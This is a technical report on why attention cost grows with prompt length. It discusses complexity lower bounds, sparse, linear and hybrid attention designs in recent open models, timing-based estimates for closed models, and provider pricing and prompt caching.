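The attention proofs can instead directly assume the orthogonal vectors conjecture, which states that no truly subquadratic algorithm works for vectors of length c log n for every constant c. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) reports that this conjecture remains open and that the new k-SAT algorithms are not known to help with it. The best known algorithm takes n^(2−1/O(log c)) steps, so its advantage over checking every pair disappears as c grows.

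Some of the attention bounds also follow directly from the orthogonal vectors hypothesis. In *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, Huang and Chen (2026) attribute the result by Duman Keles and colleagues to this hypothesis instead of SETH. They also use the hypothesis to derive a quadratic lower bound for accurate attention whenever the head width grows with n, however slowly.

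The coarse bounds by Haverbeck and colleagues rest on the hypothesis that the approximate closest-pair problem can't be solved in truly subquadratic time. Chen and Williams (2018), in *An Equivalence Class for Orthogonal Vectors*, proved that this problem and orthogonal vectors are either both solvable in truly subquadratic time or both not. The hypothesis is therefore equivalent to the orthogonal vectors conjecture, and the coarse bounds should follow from the conjecture too. This still needs checking, because Chen and Williams allow longer vectors with real-valued entries, while the attention proof uses binary vectors of length proportional to log n. *On Closest Pair in Euclidean Metric* (2018) proves that the exact closest-pair problem is hard for binary vectors of that length, assuming only the orthogonal vectors conjecture. The bound on finding important keys would also need a version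 of the conjecture that covers randomized algorithms, because its proof produces a randomized algorithm.

We have less reason to trust the conjecture than we did in September, since SETH was its main support. Other hypotheses in the same field were refuted within weeks. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted two. One concerned the problem of finding three numbers that sum to zero, and they lowered the exponent in its running time from 2 to 1.9992. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refuted another.

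Two new results give the conjecture some support. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (Zhou, 2026) derives the hardness of orthogonal vectors from a different hypothesis about formulas, for vectors whose length is a power of log n. Chukhin proved without any hypothesis that certain circuits made of AND and OR gates in a fixed number of layers can do little better than checking every pair. Such circuits are a much weaker model than an ordinary computer program, so the conjecture remains open.

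### Faster algorithms for very narrow heads

In November 2026, Huang and Chen published a truly subquadratic attention algorithm that works for all inputs, as long as the head width h stays fixed as the text grows. It does not use the refutation of SETH. Gupta and colleagues reached n^(2−1/h) in 2025, and the new algorithm lowers the exponent to 2 − 2/(⌊h/2⌋ + 1), where ⌊h/2⌋ is half the width, rounded down. For each query, both algorithms find the keys whose scores are close to the maximum and sum their contributions in groups. Keys with much lower scores have almost no weight, so the algorithms can leave them out.

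| Head width | Exponent, 2025 | Exponent, November 2026 | Reduction from n² at a million tokens, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1,000,000-fold |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.33 | 10,000-fold |
| 8 | 1.875 | 1.6 | 250-fold |
| 64 | 1.984 | 1.939 | 2.3-fold |
| 128 | 1.992 | 1.969 | 1.5-fold |

The last column ignores logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the head width. These would probably more than cancel a 1.5-fold gain, so the algorithm offers no realistic speedup for Llama 3.1 8B, whose heads have width 128. Improving the exponent further would also be hard. Huang and Chen showed that a better exponent for attention at a fixed width of 4 or more would improve the best known exponent for finding the largest dot product for each query, a problem computational geometers have studied for decades.

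### A memory bound without a hypothesis

A simple counting argument limits how far any method can compress the KV cache. Suppose n keys point in clearly different directions and each carries a value of 0 or 1. A query with a large component in the direction of one key gives that key nearly all the weight, so the output is close to that key's value. If a compressed cache answers every such query with an error clearly below 1/2, it determines all n values. There are 2^n ways to choose these values, so the cache needs at least n bits.

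In a head of width 128, each token can carry 128 such values, which requires 128 bits per token. Llama 3.1 8B stores 4,096 bits per token in each key-value head at two bytes per number. The argument therefore allows up to 32-fold compression, but the memory must still grow in proportion to the text's length. Linear attention keeps a summary of fixed size, so it cannot offer such a guarantee for arbitrarily long texts. This limit holds even if the conjectures about running time are false.

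### Why ordinary text may be easier

These lower bounds, including the one on memory, apply to methods that must work on every possible input. A single set of queries and keys on which a method fails is enough to break that guarantee, and the proofs construct such sets from hard search problems. But the queries and keys a trained model computes from ordinary text often have structure that a fast method can use, such as a few tokens that receive most of the attention.

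Haverbeck and colleagues state that their results do not exclude algorithms that perform well in practice or that assume some structure in the input. Sparsity alone would not guarantee a fast algorithm, because their bound covers inputs in which one key dominates. The algorithm must also find that key quickly, for example because related keys lie close together. Huang and Chen list two earlier methods, KDEformer and HyperAttention, that take subquadratic time when the entries are small enough or the data meet other conditions. Developers have continued to design sparse methods for practical use, such as the one in *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (2026).

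The theorems also assume softmax attention. A designer can instead train a model from the start with a mechanism that needs less computation, and the model's answers may be just as good even if its attention outputs differ from those of full attention.

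## How much of the quadratic cost remains in current models?

In the leading open models of 2026, attention work still grows with the square of the prompt's length, but some designs cut the quadratic term to about a quarter of what full attention would need, and others to a twentieth or less. The makers of closed models rarely publish such details, so outsiders have to estimate the term from response times. Those times show a clear quadratic part in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and almost none in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

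### Sliding windows

In sliding-window attention, a token uses only the most recent w tokens, for example 128. Each layer needs 4dw operations per token at any position, whereas full attention needs 4d times the token's position. Over the 500,000 tokens of the pump manuals, a layer with a window of 128 does nearly 2,000 times less attention work than a full-attention layer. Its cache also stops growing, because the layer can discard keys and values once they leave the window.

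Information from further back can move at most 127 tokens closer per layer. A 61-layer model with only such windows could connect passages up to about 7,700 tokens apart, which is less than 2% of the manuals. Designers therefore combine sliding windows with layers that can reach the whole text.

### Sparse attention with a learned selector

Sparse attention lets each token attend to a small set of earlier tokens from anywhere in the text. The model has to find that set without running full attention first. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a small selector in each layer, the "lightning indexer", which scans all earlier tokens using little compute.

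Every token has one index key, a vector of 128 numbers. The token that the layer is working on produces 64 index queries and 64 weights. To score an earlier token, the selector takes the dot product of its index key with each index query, replaces negative results with zero, multiplies each result by its weight and adds them up:

score = Σ wⱼ × max(0, qⱼ · k)

With only two queries, weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and dot products of 2 and −1, the score would be 1.4. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and runs ordinary softmax attention over them. For the last token of the pump manuals, those tokens would be 0.4% of the text.

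DeepSeek added the selector to a finished model with full attention. It first froze the rest of the model and trained the selector on 2.1 billion tokens to imitate the existing attention weights, summed over all heads. Then it switched on selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens so that the other layers could adapt.

The main attention now takes the same amount of computation for every token after the first 2,048. The selector still scores every earlier token, so its total computation grows quadratically with prompt length. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) calls this computation modest because the selector's vectors are short, but each token has 64 queries, so scoring one earlier token takes 2 × 64 × 128 = 16,384 operations per layer. That is a quarter of the 65,536 that full attention needs in a model of this shape. At position 128,000, full attention would take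 8.4 billion operations per layer, while the selector takes 2.1 billion and the main attention takes about 0.6 billion for its 2,048 tokens.

The selector also uses 8-bit numbers, which many chips process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. In decode, where memory traffic limits speed, it reads 128 bytes per earlier token in each layer instead of 1,152. The cost curves in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, which DeepSeek estimated from its own service, are consistent with these savings. Near position 128,000, the cost of a prompt token falls roughly 3.5-fold and that of an answer token roughly ninefold. The KV cache does not shrink, because each new token may select different earlier ones.

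DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality in the sparse model. It had nearly the same rating as its predecessor on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers, and scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long texts. These results are good evidence that the finished model is no worse, but weaker evidence about the effect of sparse attention itself, because the sparse model was also trained on almost a trillion more tokens.

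*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) shortens the list the selector must score. The model alternates between two kinds of layers. One merges the keys and values of every 4 tokens into a single entry, scores the merged entries and attends to the 1,024 highest-scoring ones. The other merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries. Both also have a sliding window of 128 tokens for nearby detail. At a million tokens, the selecting layers score 250,000 entries and the others attend to about 7,800. Both numbers still grow in proportion to the length of the text.

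This table gives rough estimates, based on published model dimensions, of the operations (in billions) needed to process one token at position one million. The last column gives the prompt length at which the quadratic part of prefill takes as many operations as multiplying by the weights.

| Design | Weights | Attention to a fixed number of tokens | Work that grows with position | Crossover (tokens) |
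|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, DeepSeek V3 | 74 | 0 | 4,000 | 37,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74 | 35 | 1,000 | 148,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98 | 10 | 190 | 1,050,000 |

V4-Pro's total is 27% of V3.2's, the same share that DeepSeek reports. This count treats all operations alike, although the selectors use low-precision arithmetic, which takes less compute. The part that grows with position has shrunk about 21-fold compared with full attention, but it still makes up nearly two thirds of the work for a token this far into the text.

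V4-Pro's KV cache at a million tokens is a tenth the size of V3.2's, since merging entries also saves memory. Before the final training stages, V4-Pro scores 51.5 on LongBench-V2, a test with long documents, compared with 40.2 for V3.2. But V4-Pro is a model more than twice as large, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the new attention helps or hurts performance.

### Linear attention

A linear-attention head replaces the growing cache with a table of fixed size, called its state. In a head of width 128, the state has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries, as many numbers as the keys and values of 64 tokens. For each token, the head updates the state to link the token's key to its value, and reads from the state by multiplying it by the token's query.

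Gated DeltaNet, a version that Alibaba's Qwen models use, updates the state in four steps. It shrinks all entries slightly so that old information fades, looks up the value the state currently returns for the new key, compares it with the new value, and writes back part of the difference. The update and the final reading together take about 7 × 128² operations, or 115,000, per token and head. Full attention needs more than that from about the 220th token on.

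Because the state has a fixed size, it can lose earlier information, as a toy example shows. Suppose keys have two entries, values are single numbers, nothing fades and the head writes back the full difference between the new value and the stored one. The head stores a service interval of 500 hours under the key (1, 0), so the state is (500, 0). If the text later corrects the interval to 250 under the same key, the head writes a difference of −250 and the state becomes (250, 0), which no longer contains the original 500. The oldest form of linear attention only adds values, so it would return 750.

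Suppose the second fact is instead a different part's interval, 400 hours, under a similar key, (0.6, 0.8). The state returns 0.6 × 500 = 300 for this key, so the head adds the missing 100 in the key's direction, and the state becomes (560, 80). It now returns 400 for the second part, but 560 instead of 500 for the first. Only keys at right angles leave each other's values intact, and a head of width 128 can hold at most 128 such keys.

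The memory bound in the previous section shows the same limitation for arbitrary texts, and developers see it in practice. *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) describes the state as lossy compression in which distant information blurs. In *Kimi Linear*, a report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced their own form of linear attention but found that retrieving details from long texts remained the main weakness of models that use only linear attention.

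### Hybrids divide the quadratic term by four

Zhang and colleagues therefore kept some full attention. Their model repeats a block of three linear layers and one full-attention layer. Only a quarter of the layers then contribute to the quadratic term, which falls from 2Ldn² to

2 × (L/4) × d × n² = Ldn²/2

The crossover length moves from P/(Ld) to 4P/(Ld). In a model with the shape of Llama 3.1 8B, it would rise from 61,000 to 245,000 tokens. For a prompt of a million tokens, attention would need about 4 times as many operations as the weights instead of 16 times. Doubling that prompt would still multiply total operations by 3.6, compared with 3.9 under full attention, because the attention term is smaller but still quadratic. The KV cache also falls from 131 KB to 33 KB per token.

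In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang and colleagues report the same 75% reduction in the cache for a model that has 48 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. At a million tokens, the model takes 1.84 milliseconds to generate each token of the answer, against 11.48 for the same model with full attention in every layer. The speedup is larger than the fourfold reduction in the cache because smaller caches leave room to serve more requests together.

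The hybrid did not lose quality in their tests. After identical training on 1.4 trillion tokens, it scored 84.3 on RULER, a set of synthetic tasks such as finding inserted facts, at a length of 128,000 tokens, compared with 81.3 for full attention. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with short prompts, the hybrid scored 51.0 and full attention 47.2.

The researchers also compared different mixes in smaller models, by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts new text.

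| Linear layers per full-attention layer | Perplexity on new text (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 0 (full attention only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

By this measure, a model can do without most of its full attention, but it does worse with only one full-attention layer in sixteen than with full attention in every layer. The table in *Kimi Linear* includes no all-linear model, though its first row, labeled "0:1", is easy to misread as one.

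Moonshot has since used the design at a much larger scale in Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens. The model has 69 linear and 24 full-attention layers, according to *Kimi K3*, a post from the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models. This makes the quadratic term 3.9 times smaller than it would be with full attention in every layer. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the previous model in the series had full attention in every layer. It also notes that the evidence for K3's million-token ability consists of benchmark scores, with no measurements of how its attention behaves at such lengths.

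*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) also compares hybrids with full attention, using three 25-billion-parameter models trained on the same data. One model uses full attention in every layer. The other two use it in every fourth layer, with either sliding windows of 128 tokens or Gated DeltaNet in the rest. Over nine benchmarks, the full-attention model averaged 49.9, the sliding-window hybrid 51.2 and the DeltaNet hybrid 53.8. None of these benchmarks tests long texts, where a limited memory should hurt performance most, and the paper describes the remaining full-attention layers as particularly important there.

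The finished model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, uses sparse attention even in those layers. Its selector averages the index keys of each group of four tokens and uses 4 queries instead of DeepSeek's 64. This comes to 2 × 4 × 128 / 4 = 256 operations per earlier token, 64 times fewer than in DeepSeek-V3.2, and only one layer in four has a selector. The model still has a very small quadratic term.

At a million tokens, the sparse attention layers attend to almost 500 times fewer tokens than full attention, but they were measured to run only 7.6 times faster in prefill and 4.9 times faster in decode. Most of the remaining time probably goes into scoring, sorting and fetching tokens. These speedups cover only the attention step, so the whole model gains less.

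| Test and prompt length | Full attention in every fourth layer | Sparse attention in every fourth layer |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, up to 128,000 tokens | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| RULER, 512,000 to 1 million | 90.1 | 93.0 |
| MRCR, 128,000 | 97.1 | 96.0 |
| MRCR, 256,000 | 94.2 | 93.0 |
| MRCR, 512,000 | 30.7 | 40.5 |
| MRCR, 1 million | 20.7 | 26.4 |

In this version of MRCR, the model has to pick out one of eight very similar items in a long conversation. Sparse attention scores about a point lower than full attention up to 256,000 tokens and higher beyond that. Both scores fall sharply between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, probably because this stage of training used sequences of 256,000 tokens. The drop is larger with full attention, so sparse attention can't be its cause.

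### Are these methods really subquadratic?

Sceptics argue that the efficient attention methods that work in large models are still quadratic with a smaller constant factor, and that the truly linear methods lose quality.

The technical reports largely confirm the first claim. DeepSeek's selector scores every earlier token or group of tokens, Kimi K3 has 24 layers of full attention, and Qwen's selector does n²/4 comparisons where a simpler one would do n². None of these models is subquadratic in the sense of the previous section. But for a prompt of fixed length, a constant factor can matter a great deal. In the DeepSeek models, the crossover moved from 37,000 tokens to about a million, which is the whole context window of V4-Pro. On most prompts, a user would hardly notice the difference between this and a linear method.

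The second claim is less well supported. Models with only linear attention have trouble with retrieval, and none of the reports discussed here describes a large one that matches full attention. The Kwai report argues that hybrids also handle long contexts less well. Comparisons by Moonshot and Qwen suggest otherwise, at least for hybrids in which one layer in four uses full attention. However, both companies were testing designs they wanted to use, and benchmarks may miss weaknesses that appear in longer tasks.

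The best evidence for the sceptics came from MiniMax, a Chinese company whose earlier models relied mostly on linear attention. Its October 2025 model, M2, went back to full attention in every layer. Haohai Sun, who led the model's pretraining, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* MiniMax was still working on efficient attention, but wrote in a second posting of the text (MiniMax, 2025) that the technique had "some way to go" before it could definitively beat full attention in an industrial system.

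Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* summarizes the measurements behind this. In a RULER task that asks for the most common words in a text of 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 90 and a sliding-window version scored 72. Full attention also led by 15 and 17.6 points in two translation tests. The common-words task is especially hard for sliding windows because the answer depends on the whole text. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* adds that the efficient versions did badly at multi-hop reasoning, which means connecting clues from different parts of a document. The quarry technician's question about the P-40 requires this kind of reasoning.

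MiniMax had practical reasons too. Compressed states can be sensitive to low-precision arithmetic, and some implementations lacked prompt caching or a clear way to support speculative decoding, which speeds up the answer by quickly drafting the next tokens. Raschka considers these limits of the software at the time, and prompt caching, at least, has since improved. A server can cut off a KV cache at any token and reuse it up to that point, but a linear state mixes everything before it, so the server can reuse it only from positions where it saved a copy. vLLM (2026), another widely used program for running models, changed its core so that requests to Kimi K3 can reuse part of a stored prompt without the server having to save the state at every small step.

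When M2 appeared, many readers concluded that efficient attention was dead. tscholak (2025), a developer of hybrid models, objected in the post *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax had said no such thing. Eight months later, MiniMax, which had given the strongest reasons for full attention, abandoned it again, this time for sparse attention, which keeps every token available, rather than the linear attention it had used before. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a selector that scores blocks of tokens and picks separate blocks for each group of query heads. A 109-billion-parameter model using this method performed on par with full attention and needed 28.4 times less attention computation per token at a million tokens. On Nvidia's H800 chips, prefill ran 14.2 times faster and decode 7.6 times faster. MiniMax uses the method in its M3 model.

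### What response times reveal about closed models

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the attention designs of their main models. Because the two companies price long prompts differently, the research organization Epoch AI tried to learn about these designs by measuring how time to first token (TTFT) grows with prompt length.

Each request consisted of a fixed opening of about 2,050 tokens, a random 16-digit number, text from Project Gutenberg books, and an instruction to reply only with "OK". The providers had cached the opening, but because the number was new, they had to process everything after the opening from scratch. This matters because, as NVIDIA points out, prefill behaves like decode when most of a prompt is already cached. Epoch AI included the fixed opening because it made the timings steadier. For Sonnet 5 at 250,000 tokens, the typical deviation fell from 0.35 to 0.11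 seconds, perhaps because similar requests went to the same machines.

The researchers switched off reasoning, sent one request at a time, and ran through all prompt lengths in random order before starting the next round, so that a busy hour would not affect only the long prompts. Lengths ranged from 50,000 to 850,000 tokens for the GPT models and to 900,000 for the Claude models. The number of requests was 72 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 112 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 48 for Claude Opus 5. They then fitted the curve

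TTFT = α + βx + γx²

where x is the prompt length in millions of tokens. The constant α covers fixed delays, β the linear part and γ the quadratic part. The two parts are equal at x = β/γ, which corresponds to the crossover length in the operation counts.

| Model | β | γ | β/γ (million tokens) | Fitted TTFT for 500,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.54 | 8.03 | 0.69 | 5.4 s |
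| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.57 | 10.42 | 1.11 | 9.0 s |
| GPT-6 Sol | 9.6 | 11.70 | 0.8 | 8.5 s |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 11.7 | 4.77 | 2.5 | 8.8 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.48 | 11.63 | 1.76 | 14.6 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.12 | −0.21 | – | 7.0 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.36 | 1.58 | uncertain | 12.4 s |

(For GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, β follows from the fitted times at 50,000 and 850,000 tokens, since Epoch AI gives only γ.)

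The curvature is clear for both Terra, where the 95% interval for γ is 6.8 to 9.1, and Sol, where it is 9.0 to 13.0. Network delays and queues can only add time, so a few slow requests might have bent the curve upward. Epoch AI therefore repeated the analysis with two other statistical models that treat such delays separately, and got similar curvature. For Sol, the two parts would become equal at 1.11 million tokens, just beyond its context window of 1.05 million.

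The times for Sonnet 5 lie close to a straight line. The interval for γ runs from −1.2 to 1.3, so at 900,000 tokens the quadratic part accounts for at most about one of the twelve seconds. The data for Opus 5 also fit a straight line but are much noisier. The interval for its γ runs from −6.3 to 9.7 and includes the value for Terra, so these measurements can't rule out a substantial quadratic part in Opus 5.

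Although Terra's fitted line curves upward, its time at 850,000 tokens is 11.2 seconds, slightly less than Sonnet's 11.5, because its linear term is much smaller. Up to a length of about 460,000 tokens, each additional token adds less time for Terra than for Sonnet. The difference in added time becomes large only outside the measured range. If the curves continued unchanged to 10 million tokens, another 10,000 would add 1.66 seconds for Terra and 0.13 for Sonnet. Epoch AI presents this extrapolation as a stress test, not a forecast.

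Epoch AI later added newer OpenAI models to the study. GPT-6 Astra still has a clear quadratic part, with an interval from 8.6 to 16.2. GPT-6 Sol's results are close to GPT-5.6 Sol's, but γ is 59% lower in GPT-6.1 Sol. That model takes a second longer at 50,000 tokens and 2.3 seconds less at 850,000. This would be expected if OpenAI had adopted a form of attention that takes less computation but has more fixed overhead, though a change in the serving software could have the same effect. The study has no fits for Google's models or for Claude models newer than Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

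Epoch AI concludes that the two companies made very different architectural choices. The operation counts suggest that the GPT models also use less computation than they would with full attention in every layer. Their β/γ is between 0.7 million and 2.5 million tokens, compared with 37,000 for DeepSeek V3 and 196,000 for the largest Llama 3.1, which both use full attention. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at about 1.05 million, is close to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models already used sliding windows, so it would not be surprising if the GPT models saved some computation in a similar way.

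For Sonnet, the upper end of the interval puts β/γ at roughly 10 million tokens or more. Replacing three quarters of the layers with linear attention would not produce a ratio that high, since it would raise the largest Llama's crossover only to about 780,000 tokens. A hybrid with a light selector, like Qwen's, could produce nearly linear timings and still have a quadratic term, but so could other designs, and we can't tell from the timings which one Sonnet uses.

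This comparison assumes that the chips handle weights and attention equally efficiently, and that β is mostly time spent on arithmetic. However, β also includes the time to upload the text and any other delay that grows with length.

TTFT measures how long the user waits, which may not reflect how much computation the provider uses. A provider could assign more chips to longer prompts, which would flatten the curve while the computation per request kept growing quadratically. Slower or busier hardware would raise all of a model's times, regardless of its design. The tests also provide almost no information about decode, where the size of the KV cache matters most, because each answer was a single word.

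## What do providers charge for long prompts, and what does caching save?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge by the token, so a prompt twice as long usually costs twice as much, although it takes more than twice the computation. OpenAI adds a surcharge above 272,000 tokens. All three charge 90% to 97.5% less for text their servers have recently processed. At the rates for Claude Opus 5.5, the 500,000 tokens of the pump manuals cost $2.00 per question without caching and $0.10 from the cache.

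### Current prices

The table shows standard prices for early December 2026, in dollars per million tokens. They come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform*, Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*, and OpenAI's October price list for GPT-6 Luna. Prices for OpenAI's newest large model come from TrustList's software directory page, *GPT-6.2 Astra*.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Cache write | Output | Long prompts |
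|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 | 40.00 | same rates |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 5.00 | 20.00 | same rates |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 10.00 | same rates |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.50 | all rates × 5 above 100,000 tokens |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 10.00 | 40.00 | input and cache × 2, output × 1.5 above 272,000 |
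| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.50 | input and cache × 2, output × 1.5 above 272,000 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.00 | 0.20 | – | 20.00 | same rates |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.00 | 0.15 | 3.75 from January 12, 2027 | 15.00 | same rates |

The three companies use nearly the same ratios. An output token costs five times as much as an input token in every row, and writing to the cache costs 1.25 times the input price wherever a company charges for it.

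The price of cached input has fallen faster than any other price on these lists. In September 2026, OpenAI charged 10% of the input price for cached tokens in GPT-6 Sol. For its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI lowered this to 5% and kept the other prices the same. Between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the output price fell by 20% and the cached input price by 60%. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that OpenAI attributes the low prices of these two models to better caching and more efficient inference.

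OpenAI's surcharge applies to the whole request, including the tokens below the threshold. With GPT-6.2 Astra, a prompt of 272,000 tokens costs $2.18 and one of 273,000 costs $4.37. Epoch AI described the same rule for GPT-5.6 and contrasted it with Claude's flat rates. Fable, Opus and Sonnet still have flat rates, but Haiku 5.5 does not. With Haiku 5.5, a prompt of 100,000 tokens costs one cent and one of 101,000 costs five cents.

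Other providers have moved away from surcharges. In October 2025, Anthropic still billed requests above 200,000 tokens at higher rates. Google charged twice as much for input to its third-generation Pro model above the same length, but its Gemini 4 models have one rate for all lengths.

### How the quadratic part reaches the customer

OpenAI charges for its Codex coding agent by the number of input, cached input and output tokens, each at a fixed rate per million, so the charge for each type grows in proportion to the number of tokens, not its square.

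Epoch AI illustrated the effect of surcharges with a request that has a long cached opening, 1,000 new tokens and an answer of 1,000 tokens. At current prices, it costs:

| Model | 100,000 cached tokens | 900,000 cached tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.045 | $0.205 | × 4.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.09 | $0.80 | × 8.9 |

The Opus bill grows more slowly than the prompt because the new tokens and the answer cost the same in both cases. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the surcharge almost exactly cancels this effect.

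If the response times that Epoch AI measured reflect computation, GPT-6 Astra does about 1.15 times as much computation per token for a prompt of 272,000 tokens as for a very short one, and 1.5 times as much at 922,000 tokens, the longest input it accepts. The price per token doubles at 272,000 tokens, so the surcharge more than covers the quadratic part of prefill, especially just above that threshold. It may also pay for the chip memory that a long KV cache takes away from other users, which would explain why output gets more expensive too.

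OpenAI doesn't seem to adjust the surcharge to each model's architecture. The quadratic coefficient was 59% lower for GPT-6.1 Sol than for GPT-6 Sol, but the input price still doubles for long prompts. Epoch AI warns that prices don't necessarily reflect the cost of running a model.

The jump in Haiku's price for long prompts is also larger than computation alone would suggest. Small models have a shorter crossover length, so providers have some technical reason to charge more for long prompts on them. But even with full attention in every layer, a model shaped like Llama 3.1 8B would not need five times as much computation per token as for a short prompt until about 245,000 tokens.

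Customers also wait longer for answers to long prompts. The fitted wait for 500,000 uncached tokens was between 5 and 15 seconds. Prompt length is also limited. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the prompt can use 922,000 and the answer 128,000. A company with twice as many pump manuals could not fit them all in one prompt.

### How prompt caching works

Suppose the technicians' software always puts the twelve manuals first and the question last. When the first question arrives, the server runs prefill on the whole prompt and saves the KV cache of the manuals. With Opus 5.5, this costs $2.50, the write price for 500,000 tokens.

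A second question arrives three minutes later. The server compares the new prompt with the stored one from the first token until they differ, at the start of the question. It loads the stored keys and values for the manuals and runs prefill only on the question, so the manuals now cost $0.10.

The match must be exact and start at the first token. In every layer after the first, a token's key and value depend on information that attention brought in from earlier tokens, so changing one early word makes the stored keys and values wrong for everything after it, even where the text is identical. Putting the current time at the top of each prompt would therefore mean paying full price for the manuals every time.

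The order of the documents matters for the same reason. If the company revises the third of twelve equally long manuals, the server can reuse only the first two and has to process the other 417,000 tokens again, which costs $2.08. If the revised manual were last, the update would cost $0.21. It therefore makes sense to put the documents that change least often first.

Switching models also makes a stored cache useless, because different weights produce different keys and values. *OpenAI Rolls Out Better Prompt Caching for GPT-6* (2026) lists changes to tools and settings as further causes of cache misses, and describes a diagnostic tool that compares a request with an earlier one to find the difference. Tool descriptions usually come near the start of the prompt, so OpenAI recommends keeping them and their order stable. OpenAI also introduced an instruction that developers can append to the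 end of the prompt to change how much a model reasons mid-conversation, so that the start stays the same.

Caches also expire. Anthropic's listed write prices cover five minutes of storage, though longer storage is available. In *Better prompt caching for GPT-6* (2026), OpenAI promises the discount for prompt openings that a customer reuses within 30 minutes. For GPT-6.2 Astra, customers can pay twice the usual write price to keep a cache for 12 hours.

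The customer recovers the write premium within two or three uses of the same text. With a read price of 5% of the input price, two uses cost 1.25 + 0.05 = 1.30 times the input price, compared with 2 times without caching. At the 12-hour rate, writing costs 2.5 times the input price, so the customer needs a third use to save money.

Longer storage helps when questions are rare. If technicians ask GPT-6.2 Astra one question an hour, a 30-minute cache always expires before the next question. Without caching, sending the manuals with twelve questions costs $96, including the surcharge. With a 12-hour cache, the first question costs $20 and the other eleven cost $0.40 each, for a total of $24.40.

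### What each question still costs after the first

The operation counts from the second section also show how much work caching saves. Suppose the cache holds c tokens and the question adds m new ones. Each new token takes 2P operations for the weights. The j-th new token attends to c + j tokens, which takes 4Ld(c + j) operations. The sum over all m tokens is

2Pm + 4Ldcm + 2Ldm²

When m is much smaller than c, the last term is negligible, which leaves

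operations ≈ 2Pm + 4Ldcm

The server does the quadratic work of reading the manuals, 2Ldc², only when it fills the cache. After that, the work for each question is proportional to c.

For a model shaped like Llama 3.1 8B, processing a 100-token question about 500,000 tokens of cached manuals takes 1.6 trillion operations for the weights and 26 trillion for attention to the cached tokens. Reading the manuals from scratch takes about 74,000 trillion, over 2,600 times as many. Processing the same question with ten retrieved passages and no caching takes about 70 trillion, so using the cached manuals takes less arithmetic before the answer begins.

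Writing a 200-token answer takes another 56 trillion operations with the manuals in the cache, but only 4 trillion with the passages, which brings the totals to a similar 84 and 74 trillion. Memory traffic differs much more. The chip has to fetch the whole cache for every token of the answer, and in this model the cache takes up 66 GB for the manuals and about half a gigabyte for the passages.

Caching saves more than 99.9% of the arithmetic, but providers still charge for cached tokens, probably because those tokens require attention during prefill, memory traffic during decode and storage space. All three grow in proportion to the number of cached tokens, c, so a fixed price per cached token is reasonable. With Opus 5.5, the cached manuals cost $0.10 per question and ten uncached passages cost $0.016.

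Caching reduces cost more than latency. Anthropic says it cuts the cost of long prompts by up to about 97% and their latency by about 60%. The remaining delay probably comes mostly from generating the answer, which caching does not speed up.

### How often requests hit the cache

The savings depend on the hit rate, the share of input tokens that the server finds in its cache. If h is the hit rate, and the customer pays the write price for all other tokens, the average price of an input token relative to the normal price is

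0.05h + 1.25(1 − h)

| Hit rate | Input bill relative to no caching |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.17 |
| 96% | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.06 |

Caching lowers the bill once the hit rate exceeds 21%. A token written to the cache costs 25 times as much as a token read from it, so even at a 96% hit rate, misses account for half of the input bill.

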